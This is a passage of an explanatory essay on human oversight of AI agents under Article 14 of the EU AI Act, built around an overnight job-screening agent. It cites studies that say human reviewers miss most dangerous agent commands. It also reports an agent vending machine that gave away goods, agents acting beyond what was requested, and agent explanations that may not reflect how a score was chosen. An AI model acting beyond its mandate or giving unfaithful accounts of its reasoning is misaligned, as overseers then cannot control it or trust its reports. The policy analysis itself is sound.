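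General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. If a provider presents its product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the product's intended purpose. Excluding hiring in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the assistant choosing job candidates. Read literally, this approach could make many always-on agents high-risk, because a user can ask one to sort the job applications in an inbox. The draft's general principles don't discuss email assistants. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

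Users can also change an assistant's category. If the manager of a small firm bought an assistant for ordinary mail and then set it to rank job applicants, the firm might take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. It would then be responsible for meeting the design requirements in Article 14, even though another company designed the assistant.

### An agent that screens applications overnight

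Suppose a company advertises a job and an always-on agent screens each application as it arrives. By 6 a.m. the agent has scored 300 applicants, shortlisted 20 and emailed rejections to the other 280. The recruiter who oversees it starts work at nine. The table lists ways the company and its supplier might satisfy each clause of Article 14's list.

| Clause | What would probably satisfy it | What remains unclear |
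|---|---|---|
| 4(a) Understand and monitor | Error rates from tests on past applications, and an alert when scores change sharply | Whether anyone must be on duty at night |
| 4(b) Automation bias | Training, plus occasional planted mistakes to measure how many the recruiter catches | Whether a written warning would be enough |
| 4(c) Interpret | The parts of the CV behind each score, and an explanation of what the score predicts | Whether the agent's own explanation counts if it doesn't reflect how it chose the score |
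| 4(d) Override or reverse | Rejections that wait until the recruiter has had a chance to change them | Whether an apology and a late interview count as reversing a rejection |
| 4(e) Stop | A button that halts scoring and outgoing mail, and keeps all applications for a person to read | What a safe state is when the agent has already rejected half the applicants |

The agent in the example would have trouble meeting clause (d). The recruiter can put a rejected applicant back on the list at nine, but by then the applicant has read the email and may have accepted another job. If the agent held its rejections until the recruiter arrived, the company would have a much stronger case that nobody needed to monitor it overnight.

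Holding the rejections does not give the recruiter time to check them. At two minutes each, all 300 applications take ten hours to read, while the shortlist of 20 takes 40 minutes. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist can remove weak candidates but won't find good ones among the 280 the agent rejected, despite having the power to override those rejections.

A random sample would help. If 5 per cent of the 280 rejections are wrong, that is 14 people. Reading 30 rejected applications takes an hour and has about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one of the 14. But suppose all 14 were rejected because an update made the agent mark down gaps in employment. The recruiter might see one or two of them and think each was a borderline case. Someone would have to compare rejection rates for people with and without gaps over several weeks to find the pattern. Article 14 requires systems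 to help people detect "anomalies", which could include such a pattern, but it doesn't specify how quickly they must find it.

Article 26 is also vague about how much time the recruiter must have for oversight. A trained recruiter with authority to stop the agent can't do much if the company allows only half an hour a day. The duty to give overseers the "necessary support" might include enough time, but it sets no minimum. The company must also tell applicants that it uses the system. This might help it find mistakes sooner, since qualified applicants have more reason to question a rejection if they know that software screened them.

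### Can people do the job the law gives them?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, raised a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. In his view, requiring it then makes matters worse, because flawed systems appear safe and agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility. In the hiring example, the company could blame the recruiter for approving a bad rejection even though nobody could have read all the rejections.

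The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of practical cases, gives this objection some support. In one case, a background-check process formally includes human review, but the software heavily influences who advances. In another, humans formally oversee drivers' pay at a ride-hailing company, but in practice the algorithm sets it and appeals rarely change anything. The Commission uses such facts to explain why these systems are high-risk. Article 14 requires human oversight of them, which will help only if it is better than the oversight they already had.

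Article 14 partly addresses Green's objection. It requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and it describes oversight as a way to deal especially with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. A provider therefore shouldn't be able to excuse an inaccurate system by appointing someone to check it. But the article sets no minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. A regulator could ask what share they do catch, and a company could measure it by planting mistakes. Without such evidence, the objection seems strong, particularly since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

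Human oversight can work under some conditions, so a provider should have to show that its own product meets them. In Yan's experiment, people who judged each action blocked about 60 per cent of those that nobody had requested. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, therefore goes too far in saying there is no evidence that oversight reduces risk.

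Agents make this harder to show. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Their example is a vending machine that Anthropic let its model Claude run. In the first experiment, the agent lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. It did much better in the company's offices after Anthropic improved the models and the oversight, including by adding a second agent as "CEO". But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

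The vending machine case shows why an overseer may not learn enough from a provider's tests about an agent's limits in a new workplace, although a vending machine is not high-risk and one bad deployment doesn't show how often this happens. The recruiter may also be using a screening agent that one company built on another company's language model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents worsen the gaps in what these companies know about one another's work. If the supplier changes how the model processes CVs and the agent's builder doesn't notice, the recruiter will be relying on an outdated description.

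### Oversight before the agent starts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving much of the overseer's work to before and after a run. Its example is a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, including some about confidential work. She would lose most of the agent's benefit by approving each message, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may notice harm too late to prevent it.

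She would instead write a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints and values, along with the conditions under which the agent must ask for help. For example, she might forbid the agent to discuss unpublished results and tell it to ask her before replying to a journalist. The agent then works within the agenda by itself. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, and revises the agenda for the next run.

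This should include the purposes behind the permitted actions as well as the actions themselves. Baum and colleagues distinguish "proximal" reasons, which concern the immediate action, from "distal" ones, such as long-term plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge correctly but still fail to follow its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A human assistant learns such wishes from training and conversation, and a manager can ask whether the assistant understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent can't reliably learn them this way, so people must state them explicitly.

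The proposal could fail at four points. In the hiring example, the company might forget to write a rule about employment gaps (specification). If it did write one, the software might mistranslate it (translation), or the agent might break it (compliance). The recruiter might then overlook the mistake in the log (inspection). Distinguishing these failures helps to decide who should have prevented the mistake.

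Baum and colleagues also hold that the person who sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even when not at fault, because that person could have taken precautions. This is a moral position, not a rule in the Act. Under it, a recruiter who merely pressed "approve" is harder to blame if someone else at the company wrote the agenda. The position seems less fair if the recruiter also wrote the agenda but had no way to learn about the agent's weaknesses.

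The paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't test whether people can write good agendas. The evidence from other cases is discouraging. Luo and colleagues repeatedly had to correct their list of limits for a cooling plant, although it covered only 12 settings. In Yan's experiment, most people who could set rules in advance chose to let the assistant ask them later. A hiring policy would be harder to write than either, because it has to define what it means to judge a person fairly. Simple limits that software can enforce, such as sending no rejections before 9 a.m., look more promising.

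Baum and colleagues consider their approach arguably compatible with Article 14 and intend it to supplement live oversight. The article lets providers build measures into a system beforehand. But clauses (d) and (e) would still apply even with a careful agenda, so the recruiter would still need a way to override and stop the agent.

### Mandatory approvals or the ability to intervene

In its February 2026 study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic argued that rules should ensure people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than prescribe a pattern of approvals. The company sells agents that are more convenient with fewer approvals, so it has an interest in this view. But its argument fits the evidence that people who answer many prompts catch few dangerous actions.

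Article 14 already takes roughly this approach, except for biometric identification. The two-person requirement there may be less protective than it sounds. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If two people each caught wrong matches at that rate, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 25 per cent. They would catch fewer if both found the same cases difficult. Comparing two faces is a different task from reading a command, so the real rates may be much higher, but the rule doesn't require anyone to measure them.

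Anthropic's break-ins showed that a stop button is useless if nobody knows there is a reason to press it, so a law that requires one also needs to ensure that someone finds out in time. If an action can't be undone, an approval step at least delays the harm until somebody has reviewed the action.

The hiring company could combine several kinds of oversight. The agent would score applications at night without approval, and software would pause it if the scores suddenly changed. Each morning, the recruiter would read the shortlist and a random sample of the other applications before releasing any rejections. Once a month, someone else would compare rejection rates across groups of applicants. With the invented figures used earlier, the recruiter's part would take an hour and 40 minutes a day, and the company would have to decide whether the agent still saved enough time to be worth using.
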